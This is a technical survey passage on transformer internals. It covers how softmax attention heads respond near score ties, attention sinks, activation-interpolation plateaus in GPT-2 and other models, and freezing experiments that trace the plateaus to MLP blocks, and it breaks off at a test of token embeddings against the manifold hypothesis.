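Take again a head that divides its weight between two tokens, the first of which outscores the second by $d$. It copies the vector $v_1$ from the first and $v_2$ from the second. Let the sharpness $\beta$ be a number that multiplies both scores before the softmax. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every entry of the matrix that produces the scores. The head's output is

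$$w\,v_1+(1-w)\,v_2 ,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}} .$$

As $d$ changes, the output moves along the straight line between $v_1$ and $v_2$. Suppose a change in the input takes $d$ from 0.5 to $-0.5$. With $\beta=1$, the weight on the first token falls from 0.62 to 0.38, and the output moves about a quarter of the distance between the two vectors. With $\beta=10$, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, and the output moves almost the whole distance.

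The output changes with $d$ at the rate

$$\beta\,w(1-w)\,(v_1-v_2) .$$

The product $w(1-w)$ is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, as the bound from Yudin and colleagues implied. The maximum slope is therefore $\beta/4$ times the distance between the two vectors, or 0.25 times that distance at sharpness 1 and 2.5 times at sharpness 10.

Away from the tie, the sharper head is less sensitive. At $d=0.5$, the slope is 0.24 times the distance for sharpness $\beta=1$ and 0.07 times the distance for $\beta=10$. At $d=1$, these factors fall to 0.20 and 0.0005. Sharpening a head therefore concentrates nearly all its response in a narrow band around the tie. The weight goes from 90% to 10% over a range of $d$ of width $4.4/\beta$, which is 4.4 for $\beta=1$ and 0.44 for $\beta=10$.

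### Heads with many tokens

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) derive the general version of this slope in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. The reading position has a query vector, $q$. Each token $t$ it can read has a key, $k_t$, and a message, $m_t$, the vector the head would copy from that token. The score of token $t$ is the dot product of $q$ and $k_t$, and softmax turns the scores into weights $a_t$.

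If the query moves by a small vector $\epsilon$, the score of token $t$ changes by $k_t\cdot\epsilon$. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the weight $a_t$ changes by $a_t\,(k_t-\bar k)\cdot\epsilon$, where $\bar k$ is the average key, weighted by attention. Adding up the effects on all the messages gives the change in the head's output:

$$\sum_t a_t\, m_t\,(k_t-\bar k)^{\top}\epsilon .$$

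The sum in front of $\epsilon$ is the covariance between messages and keys, weighted by attention. For two tokens it reduces to $w(1-w)(m_1-m_2)(k_1-k_2)^{\top}$, which contains the same factor $w(1-w)$ as before.

A near-tie therefore makes a head sensitive only if the tied tokens have different keys and different messages. If their keys are the same, their scores rise and fall together. If the head moves its weight between two occurrences of the same word and copies nearly the same vector from each, its output barely changes.

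When one token has all the weight, which Menary and colleagues call sparse attention, the covariance is zero. Small changes to the query or the keys, which determine where the head attends, then have no effect on the output. But the head still passes on any change in the selected token's message in full.

### How large a lead has to be

Theorists often study hard attention, which uses an argmax in place of the softmax. A softmax head comes close to it when the top token has a large enough lead. If that token outscores each of the other $n-1$ tokens by at least $\gamma$, the others together get at most this share of the weight:

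$$\frac{(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma}} .$$

With a lead of $\gamma=5$, the limit is 0.7% if there is one other token but 87% if there are 999, because the same lead has less effect in a longer text. With 999 other tokens, a lead of 10 lowers the limit to 4.3%.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, prove a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the text. It requires the scores to fall off on both sides of the top token, so that a token $j$ positions away trails by at least $j\gamma$. The outputs of soft and hard attention then differ by at most

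$$4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max} ,$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value among the numbers the head can copy. The limit is 2.7% of $v_{\max}$ for $\gamma=5$ and 0.02% for $\gamma=10$. Without the condition on how the scores fall off, their bound includes a factor of $n$. They credit a 2022 paper by Edelman and colleagues with an earlier bound based on the lead.

Near a tie, these bounds are uninformative. At $\gamma=0$, the second bound allows a difference of $4v_{\max}$, but two weighted averages of numbers with absolute value at most $v_{\max}$ can differ by at most $2v_{\max}$. The bounds are informative between switches, where a sharp head's output is almost constant as long as the messages stay the same.

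Yang and colleagues also point out that there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Leaving aside exact ties, the top attention score's smallest lead over the next score on any of these texts is therefore greater than zero. Sharpening every head enough would make attention nearly hard on all of them, so no head would be halfway through a switch. Yang and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer sharpened in this way can imitate a hard-attention transformer with the same parameters, although their analysis omits layer normalisation. The required sharpness grows as the smallest lead shrinks. In the worst case, extra sharpness also magnifies errors from earlier layers.

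### When noise changes the selected token

Small disturbances don't change which token a sparse head attends to, but a large enough one makes it switch to another token. Menary and colleagues call this switch "circuit collapse". A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together, and a single wrong selection can break it. In a well-known example, a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, and the model has to predict "Potter". One head, reading at the first "Potter", attends to the previous token and records that it was "Harry". At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer attends to the token with that record and copies "Potter" from it. If the first head attends to the wrong token, the record is wrong and the second head can't use it to find "Potter".

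Layer normalisation could cause the disturbance. Suppose a token's vector is the sum of a part that encodes its position, with length 3, and a perpendicular part that encodes which word it is, with length 4. The whole vector has length 5. Normalisation divides the vector by a factor proportional to its length, so the position part ends up with length 0.6, up to a constant. If a second token has a position part of the same length but a word part of length 5.2, its whole vector has length 6, and its position part shrinks to 0.5. A head that uses only the position part would then give the second token a score one-sixth lower because its word part is longer.

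Menary and colleagues prove that this interference disappears only if each part of the vector always has the same length and all the parts are perpendicular. They expect training to bring a model close to this arrangement on familiar text, and they expect more interference on unfamiliar combinations.

The interference changes the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't change which token leads. A change in the keys can. Suppose the leading key's length changes by a fraction $\kappa_1$ and another token's by $\kappa_2$. If both scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are positive, the second token overtakes when

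$$\frac{s_1}{s_2}<\frac{1+\kappa_2}{1+\kappa_1} .$$

If two tokens have attention scores of 50 and 45, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. If the first token's key shrinks by 5% and the second's grows by 5%, the scores become 47.5 and 47.25, and the first token's weight drops to 56%. With changes of 6%, the scores are 47 and 47.7, and its weight is 33%. The second token overtakes the first at about 5.3%. Collapse is therefore steep but continuous, although Menary and colleagues describe it as a phase transition.

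Doubling both scores, to 100 and 90, would make the transition steeper but leave the crossing at 5.3%, because the condition depends only on the ratio of the scores. Separation between its keys protects a head from this switch. If the keys have similar lengths and the leader's key points in the same direction as the query, another token can overtake when $\theta^2/2 < \kappa_2-\kappa_1$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between that token's key and the query. If the length changes differ by 10 percentage points, a token can overtake when its key is within about 26 degrees of the query.

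### The addition experiment

To see how easily this happens in a trained model, Menary and colleagues trained a transformer with ten layers and twelve heads per layer on sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846), written one character at a time. It correctly predicted 91.4% of the answer tokens on new sums of the same kind. They then randomly lengthened and shortened vectors inside the model and counted how often a sparse head's leading token changed.

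When noise was added to each layer separately, 1% of the sparse attention distributions switched to another token at a noise level of 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share switched at 7.5% and 5.5%. For comparison, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to in the undisturbed model had lengths within 20% of the typical length for that head. The noise was therefore no larger than the variation the model already handled, but the model had learned to work with that variation, whereas the noise was unrelated to the content of the sum.

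Attention switches don't explain most of the damage from small disturbances. Noise of 1%, applied to queries, keys and messages in every layer at once, cut accuracy by roughly 10%. Menary and colleagues then disturbed only the queries and keys, first in sparse heads, which gave at least 95% of their weight to one token, and then in non-sparse heads, whose top token had less than 70%. At noise levels of a few percent, the model was stable when they disturbed the sparse heads, and the non-sparse heads accounted for the loss of accuracy.

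The covariance formula predicts this pattern because a head that divides its weight responds to every small change in its scores. Menary and colleagues caution that the pattern could also arise because non-sparse heads are more common or do more important work, and because noise in an early layer has more layers in which to build up.

These results come from one small model family and one narrow task. The researchers added artificial noise independently to each head and did not observe a real input causing interference. They also trained a model that normalises queries, keys and values after the head has extracted them, which relaxes the strict requirement on lengths and angles. This model did about as well as the standard design on familiar sums, with 91.0% accuracy, but worse on sums with more numbers than it had seen in training, scoring 46.8% against 66.7%. The comparison therefore gives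 no evidence that interference harms the standard design.

### Why training produces sharp heads

In a real model, training determines the sharpness of attention, which the two-token example leaves as a free choice. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a single attention layer in which only the part that produces the scores is trained. Under certain conditions, gradient descent makes the trained vector longer without limit. Its direction can settle on the one that separates a selected token from the others by the widest possible margin. Lengthening the vector multiplies every score by the same factor, which corresponds to a steadily growing $\beta$ in the two-token formula.

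*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses what happens when training adjusts both how much a model attends to each token and what it copies from that token. The paper uses a simplified model with a score and a value vector for each token. The model's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the softmax of the scores, and it is trained to classify an example correctly. Training raises the scores of the tokens whose value vectors support the right answer more than average.

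Training also improves each value vector in proportion to the weight its token already has. A token that starts slightly ahead therefore gets more weight, which makes its vector improve faster and increases its weight further. Varre and colleagues prove that the token with the best initial vector always stays ahead, and that its weight converges to 1 while the others converge to 0. This happens even though the model could produce an equally good output by spreading its weight across tokens.

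The convergence is slow. The upper limit on the other tokens' weights shrinks only with the logarithm of training time, so the theorem does not imply perfectly all-or-nothing attention after a realistic amount of training. The effect is also weaker for other training goals. If the model has to match a fixed target vector, the pressure fades as the fit improves, and the weights become uneven without reaching 0 and 1. The same happens, at least in simulations, if the model has to match a probability distribution. Language modelling probably involves both situations, because some texts leave only one plausible next word and others many.

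Softmax matters here because one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Varre and colleagues didn't see the same polarisation when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1. They also compared two seven-billion-parameter language models with matching training set-ups, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. On random samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, they measured the average share of each head's attention on its top token. Heads in the softmax model were significantly sparser.

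The theory explains why a head might become sharp, but not how often it switches. In the simplified model, the scores are learned directly, so they are the same for every text. In a transformer, the scores depend on the text, and a sharp head's highest score may be well above the second highest on nearly every input or close to it on many inputs.

### Heads that switch on and off

Many heads often attend to the first token of the text, which is commonly a special beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. A softmax head can't give every token a weight of zero, but when it has nothing useful to copy, it can add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting its weight on a token whose message is close to zero.

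*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a head can turn off in any other way. The head might attend to several tokens whose messages cancel out, or to the current token if that token's message is zero. The paper proves that neither works if the head must also copy those tokens' content elsewhere in the text, because a head can't copy content from a token whose message is zero.

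The proof assumes that the beginning marker's message is exactly zero and places conditions on the geometry of the other vectors. Súkeník and colleagues checked these assumptions in trained models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, no other token's vector pointed even partly in the same direction as the marker's. This satisfies one of the conditions. It also makes a sink easy to form, because a head can score the marker highest by favouring the direction opposite to the current token's vector.

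A head can also stop moving information between tokens by having each token attend to itself, although it still changes that token's vector. Súkeník and colleagues counted heads with at least 40% of their attention weight on the current token. These heads made up 6% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. In Llama, they were more than a tenth of the heads that weren't sinks, so well over 90% of its heads must have counted as sinks. But the threshold for a sink was also 40%, so a head of either kind could still take more than half its input from other tokens.

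Self-attention is rarer partly because it needs a more complicated score matrix. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours the sink. In the simplest case that Súkeník and colleagues consider, with $T$ tokens after the marker, the penalty on the matrix is proportional to $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and to $T+1$ for self-attention. For 99 tokens, these values are 10 and 100.

Súkeník and colleagues call a sink a hard attention switch, meaning that it turns a head on and off. The two-token formula covers this case if $v_2$, the vector copied from the marker, is zero. The output is then $w\,v_1$, which grows from almost zero to nearly $v_1$ as the other token's attention score rises past the marker's. A head that attends to an earlier "Harry" could behave like this, attending to the marker until the name appears a second time. The transition is as steep as a switch between two ordinary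 tokens whose copied vectors are the same distance apart.

While such a head is inactive, its output is very stable. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text that starts with it. A head with all its weight on that token therefore adds the same vector whatever the rest of the text contains. The paper doesn't test how small a change of input can activate an inactive head.

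### From one head to the whole model

Even a complete switch in one head may have little effect once the model adds up the outputs of all the heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer. If their outputs were perpendicular and equally long, the sum would be about 3.5 times as long as a single output. Replacing one output with a new one of the same length, perpendicular to all 12, would move the sum by 1.4 times the length of a single output, or about 41% of the sum's length. If the residual stream were five times as long as the sum, the switch would move it by only 8% of its length, and later layers could then amplify or reduce the difference.

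Varre and colleagues provide some evidence that extra heads weaken the effect. They divided a vocabulary into separate groups and trained small transformers to identify which group the tokens in a sequence came from. Any single token is enough to identify the group, so a model could safely spread its attention. They tried to change the prediction by replacing one token. This was easy in a softmax model with one layer and one head, but became harder as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

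This experiment doesn't isolate attention switches. The replacement may have drawn the head's attention from another token, or it may have replaced the token the head was already attending to, in which case the message changed but the attention didn't move. The task also provides a correct answer at any token a head attends to, whereas in ordinary text the information a model needs may be in one place that only a few heads attend to.

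Heads might also switch together. Normalisation rescales a token's vector before it reaches any head in the layer, so a change in the vector's length affects that token's scores in every head. Several heads could then stop attending to the same token at once, producing a larger combined change than if they had switched independently. Menary and colleagues used independent noise for each head, but acknowledge that real interference may be correlated.

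None of these papers reports how often heads in large models come close to a tie on ordinary text. Average sparsity doesn't show this, because a head whose top token gets 90% of the weight on average might give it 90% every time, or might give it 100% at four positions out of five and be exactly tied at the fifth. In principle, researchers could find out by recording the two highest scores for every head and position, along with the difference between the two messages, and then changing the input slightly to see how much each switch affects the model's output. Without those measurements, a steep change in a model's output can't be assumed to come from attention. One experiment that froze parts of a model during interpolation traced its activation plateaus to the MLP blocks instead.

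## Experiments that interpolate between activations

Researchers can look for steep changes by moving one of a model's internal vectors in small steps and recording the output at each one. The vector, called an activation, is usually the residual stream at a single position.

### The procedure

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They ran a model on both prompts and saved the activation after the first layer at the last position, $A$ for the first prompt and $B$ for the second. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced $A$ with the blend $A+\alpha(B-A)$, and let the remaining layers finish. Replacing an activation in this way is known as patching. They used 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$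 from 0 to 1, and for each one measured how far the final activation had moved:

$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert ,$$

where $F$ stands for all the layers after the first.

The two prompts differ only in their last token, which a left-to-right model does not use to compute the vectors at earlier positions. Those vectors are therefore identical in both runs, so at $\alpha=1$ the patched run reproduces the second prompt's output exactly. Dividing $d(\alpha)$ by $d(1)$ gives a curve that goes from 0 to 1, which would be a straight line if the remaining layers were a linear function. A curve that stays near 0, climbs quickly and then stays near 1 has two activation plateaus with a steep transition between them. Each plateau is a slice through a stable region, a part of activation space where the output hardly changes.

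### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved a single activation in GPT-2 Small in random directions. In one version of the experiment, they rotated the activation while keeping its length constant, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. The probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

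Their main measure was KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can show a plateau followed by a steep rise even when the scores of the possible next tokens change at a constant rate. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the difference between their scores falls steadily from 5 to $-5$. The KL divergence from the starting probabilities is 1% of its final value a quarter of the way along, 13% halfway and 51% at three quarters.

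Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw this effect in GPT-2 Small. When they changed the activation just before the final matrix, with no layers left to flatten anything, the KL curve still looked like a step. They therefore relied on ordinary distance at the last layer. Those curves also rose sharply, but they sloped steadily upwards before the rise. A "plateau" is a gentle slope, as we should expect from the proof that GPT-2's output can't be exactly constant over a region.

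The contrast between real and artificial starting points also appeared when the effect was measured by distance at the last layer instead of KL divergence. In 1,000 perturbations of each kind, those starting from real activations typically had to go further before this distance reached a fixed threshold. When Giglemiani and colleagues blended one real activation into another, the steepest change came on average 52% of the way along, and usually between 30% and 70%.

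### A flaw in the sensitive-directions result

Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that GPT-2's output changes sooner when an activation moves towards another real activation than when it moves towards an artificial one. This suggested that the model is especially sensitive to directions that carry meaning.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the earlier comparison couldn't separate the effect of adding some of the target activation from the effect of removing some of the original. The experiment moved an activation $x$ towards a target $t$ by adding a multiple of $t-x$. For example, adding $0.3(t-x)$ gives $0.7x+0.3t$, which includes 30% of the target but also removes 30% of the original.

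Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to $x$. They tested this on about 2 million tokens at the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small. The new directions changed the output less than the old ones, and it made little difference whether the two activations were real or artificial. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was now less confident in the result about directions. This doesn't affect the result about plateaus, which comes from comparing starting points.

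### Larger models and longer training

Janiak and colleagues first tried six hand-written pairs of prompts on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves, while the three dissimilar pairs gave curves with two plateaus and a steep transition. Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, and they report that a larger set of pairs, filtered by steepness, supports this.

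The hand-written pairs are weak evidence for it. "Picked up the phone to call her" and "to call him" count as dissimilar, while "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in" count as similar. The model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", so the boundary may depend more on the model's next-token prediction than on the word's meaning. Dividing by $d(1)$ also removes the size of the total change, so a straight curve for "mist" and "dust" doesn't show that the output barely changed, as it must if both are in the same stable region.

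Janiak and colleagues ran the main experiment on three Qwen2 models and two OLMo models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In both families, larger models had steeper transitions. They repeated the experiment on versions of the OLMo models saved during training. The curves were close to straight with random weights and steepened as training went on. The smaller OLMo model's curves stopped steepening earlier than the larger one's.

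The untrained models are a useful control because they have the same layers as the trained ones and went through the same blending procedure. The extra steepness in the trained models must therefore come from training. The passages are less ideal because they are unrelated. Patching in the second passage's last activation leaves the other nine positions as they were in the first passage, so even at $\alpha=1$ the model is responding to a mixture of two texts.

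Janiak and colleagues also mapped flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space. Each slice passed through three real activations, and they coloured each point by how closely the model's output there matched its output for each of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them sharpened.

A steep transition might come from a single corner in the MLP function, like the one in ReLU. These corners divide activation space into polytopes, flat-sided regions in which the network is exactly linear. To compare polytopes with stable regions, Janiak and colleagues looked at gates, numbers inside an MLP block that control how much of each entry the block passes on. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, at least hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between the start and end of an interpolation, although the output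 usually crossed only one boundary. The full number could be higher, because the count leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that changed sign and then changed back. One corner therefore can't account for a boundary. But the count doesn't show where along the path the gates changed sign, so it is only indirect evidence that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma, and they don't explain why. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five other models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations instead of blending pairs of them, so the earlier Gemma result may have depended on the method or on the version of Gemma. There is very little evidence for larger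 models. *There are walls in Language Models*, by Jimenez, describes separate regions in Gemma 3 27B, but it is an exploratory forum post about a single model.

### Freezing attention and MLP blocks

In a 2025 experiment on GPT-2 Large, published as a forum post, researchers looked for the part of the model that produces plateaus. They blended the activations of two texts that differed only in their last token and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the transition between them. When the researchers started the blend at a later layer, fewer layers acted on it and the final curve was gentler. Janiak and colleagues had seen the same in Qwen2-1.5B, where patching after the seventh layer gave a smoother curve than patching after the first.

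Several layers that each have a gradual effect can together produce a nearly abrupt transition. Suppose each layer takes a point that is a fraction $t$ of the way from $A$ to $B$ and moves it to $3t^2-2t^3$. The slope of this function never exceeds 1.5. A point 40% of the way along moves to 35% after one layer, then to 28%, 20%, 10% and 3% after the next four. After five layers, the slope at the midpoint is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. Adding more layers makes the transition steeper, but it remains continuous for any finite number of layers.

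The researchers then froze the output of each layer's attention block at its average over all the steps of the interpolation. Attention could no longer contribute to any change along the path, but the curve kept nearly the same shape. Freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely.

Two further measurements point to the MLP blocks. The blocks responded most strongly to small input changes at the steps where the overall curve was steepest. More of their internal entries also changed sign at those steps, relative to how far the input had moved. The increase was moderate, which suggests that corners are more common near a boundary but also occur elsewhere.

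Layer normalisation was not necessary, since the curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without it. That model began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and was trained further after the normalisation was removed, so a model trained without it from the beginning might behave differently.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They also attribute this behaviour mainly to the MLP blocks, based on their own observations and the earlier work.

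### What freezing shows about attention switches

GPT-2 Large still has plateaus when no attention head's output changes, so attention switches can't be the main cause of the plateaus in this experiment. An attention head could produce plateaus in principle, because it responds strongly to changes in its attention scores only when those scores are nearly tied.

This conclusion doesn't extend to every change of input, because the researchers only blended the last token. The blend could change the query, key and message at that position, but the keys and messages at all earlier positions stayed fixed. Changing an earlier word could alter its key and message, which every later position can attend to, so heads at many positions could switch. In the "Harry Potter" example, changing the first "Harry" could stop the second from attending to "Potter". The freezing experiment didn't test a case like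 this.

The post also illustrates the result with only a few pairs of prompts, and attention might matter more for a pair whose last tokens make a head attend to different earlier words. Finlayson and colleagues can't settle this, because in some of their experiments they removed all the preceding text except the beginning marker, which left the heads with almost nothing to switch between. A more direct test would blend an earlier word while holding the attention weights fixed, and check whether the steep transition disappears.

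### Blending a word inside a question

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended words before the end of the prompt. In one example, they asked Llama 3 "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the blend moved from one fruit to the other, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed smoothly.

They then used 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions per pair and 40 steps per interpolation. Blending requires both versions of a question to have the same number of tokens, which left 59% of the cases across six models. For each case, they divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the range of that probability. With the path length set to 1, a straight line scores 1. The average score was 6.2, and the models' averages ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 8B to 9.3 for Phi 3 Medium. At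 a slope of 6.2, the probability would cover its whole range in 16% of the path. A true jump would fall between two neighbouring blends and score about 40, so the typical transition was much gentler than the steepest that 40 steps could detect.

This average is hard to interpret, though, because dividing by the range inflates the score when the answer hardly changes. If the probability of "yes" only varies between 95% and 96%, a tiny change can count as steep. Half the questions were designed to have the same answer for both objects, so this probably happened often.

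The intermediate outputs weren't always a mixture of the two originals. In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range between its two end values along the path. When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, several models answered "green" partway between "red" and "yellow". These cases don't fit a picture with one plateau for each word and a single boundary between them.

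Later tokens could get information about the blended word only through attention, so this experiment includes the kind of change that the freezing experiment left out. But Marro and colleagues didn't record attention weights, so we don't know whether any attention head switched.

In another experiment they altered the attention weights directly. They gave each token a "duration", a number that multiplies its exponentiated score before softmax divides by the total, so a token with duration 0.5 counts half as much as usual. They showed Llama 3 the word "apple" four times, asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned, and gradually reduced the duration of the repeated words. The most probable answer took every value from 1 to 4, and the probabilities changed smoothly between them. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have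 if duration had no effect.

The continuity in these results already follows from the architecture, but the experiments also showed that the models responded sensibly to inputs they had never seen in training, and that the changes were usually moderately steep.

### Smooth probabilities and sudden changes of text

Someone who saw only Llama 3's most probable answer would see the count change abruptly from one number to another. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, produces this kind of abrupt change whenever two tokens tie for most probable.

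The effect grows in longer outputs. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one, so once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Two almost identical activations can lead to completely different paragraphs. Sampling many answers according to their probabilities would show a smooth change, because the share of each answer would shift gradually.

### Blends that no text produces

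Even when researchers measure activations directly, the point halfway between two of them may be one that no text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests three common ways of editing a model's internal state. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution by more than the difference between two natural samples. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that the measured effect of a patch includes interactions with the rest of the model, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

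In interpolation experiments, the steep transition usually lies near the middle of the path, far from both real activations. These experiments therefore mostly provide evidence about boundaries in regions where ordinary text may never produce activations.

Straight-line blending also turns the activation's direction at an uneven rate. If two activations are perpendicular and equally long, their midpoint is only 71% as long, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. Normalisation removes the difference in length, but the uneven turning still bends the curve slightly into an S-shape. This effect can't explain much, since the untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight curves under the same procedure. The GPT-2 Large experiment avoided it by rotating from one direction to the other.

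Finlayson and colleagues provide the best evidence that the boundaries are related to real text. They drew a circle around the origin through the directions of two activations, passed its points through several layers, and measured how fast the output changed as the input moved around the circle. Between two natural activations, the output sped up and then slowed down, a pattern they call a velocity barrier. Between two artificial activations there was typically no barrier, even when the artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as natural ones. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. If the barriers were a generic side effect of blending vectors, both kinds of pair should have had them.

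One of their results fits less well with the work on GPT-2. The output changed no more slowly at natural activations than at artificial ones, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel had found plateaus only around natural ones. The studies used different models, layers and measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

### Are the plateaus a form of error correction?

Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus through superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language, that the model represents as a direction in activation space. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. The model would need to remove this interference before it builds up over many layers.

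A threshold could do this. Suppose an MLP entry computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2)$, where $x$ is the strength of a feature. Any interference below 0.2 then disappears. A small push in a random direction spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold, so the output hardly changes. A larger push takes some features over the threshold, and the output starts to change.

If this is right, a push along a single feature should move an activation off the plateau sooner than an equally large push divided between two features. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a direction for each concept by averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an activation towards each of two concepts and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the response in a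 late layer passed a threshold. They avoided the problem with the earlier work on sensitive directions by making every direction perpendicular to the original activation, so that a given rotation always removed the same share of it.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sines of the angles at which the two single directions leave the plateau, and $s$ the sine of the angle for a mixture. If the mixture has components $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ along the two directions, the fitted rule is

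$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

If two directions are equally sensitive, a mixture of them leaves the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone when $p=2$, and at a larger angle when $p>2$. Superposition also requires a model to give special treatment to more directions than it has dimensions, which is impossible with $p=2$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found $p\approx 2.3$ for concept directions, and about 2 for random directions and for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The result for concept directions held in all six models.

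The effect is consistent but small. With $p=2.3$ and two equally sensitive directions, $s$ is $2^{1/2-1/2.3}$ times as large for an even mixture as for a single direction, an increase of about 5%. The models do treat these directions differently, but we would expect a bigger difference if every feature had a strict threshold.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial activations got shorter in many layers, whereas natural ones tend to get longer as they pass through a model. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at rates closer to those of natural ones. They interpret this as the model moving the artificial activations back towards natural regions. But length is a limited measure of this, because a vector could return to a normal growth rate without coming to represent anything that a real text would.

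An experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which thresholds on individual features cause plateaus. If that version were right, an artificial activation made of a few features should have a plateau like a real one. They built such activations from the components found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break each activation into a small number of interpretable parts. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus, even when they matched how often the components occur and the angles between them. Either the autoencoder hadn't found the features that the model uses, or plateaus depend on which features occur together.

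Steep transitions may also arise without interference. Training rewards a model for predicting "quiet" after one prompt and "a" after another but never tests the activations in between, so a model that makes confident predictions could develop steep transitions because nothing discourages them. This would explain why the curves steepen with training and why "her" and "him" lie on opposite sides of a boundary, but it doesn't obviously explain why concept directions differ from random ones. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their plateau result might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

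Whichever explanation is right, the transitions in these experiments are steep and continuous, because none of the models has a router that selects experts.

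## Statistical tests of the shape of the token-embedding space

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Michael Robinson, Sourya Dey and Tony Chiang tested whether a language model's token embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. The table of token embeddings is the simplest set of vectors in a language model, and in GPT-2 it consists of 50,257 points in 768-dimensional space.

Programs that fit a manifold to data can't show whether the data lie on one, because they find some smooth surface however badly it fits the points. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan published a test for this in 2016, but Robinson and colleagues point out that it is unusable in practice because it leaves key constants unspecified.

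### Counting neighbours to measure dimension

Suppose points cover a flat sheet evenly. Doubling the radius of a circle on the sheet quadruples the number of points inside. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number, and in a solid it multiplies the number by eight. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within radius $r$ is $N(r)=c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$, so

$$\log N(r)=\log c+d\log r .$$

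A plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$ is therefore a straight line with slope $d$. Robinson and colleagues choose a token, count the tokens within each radius of it, and take the slope as the dimension of the set near that token.

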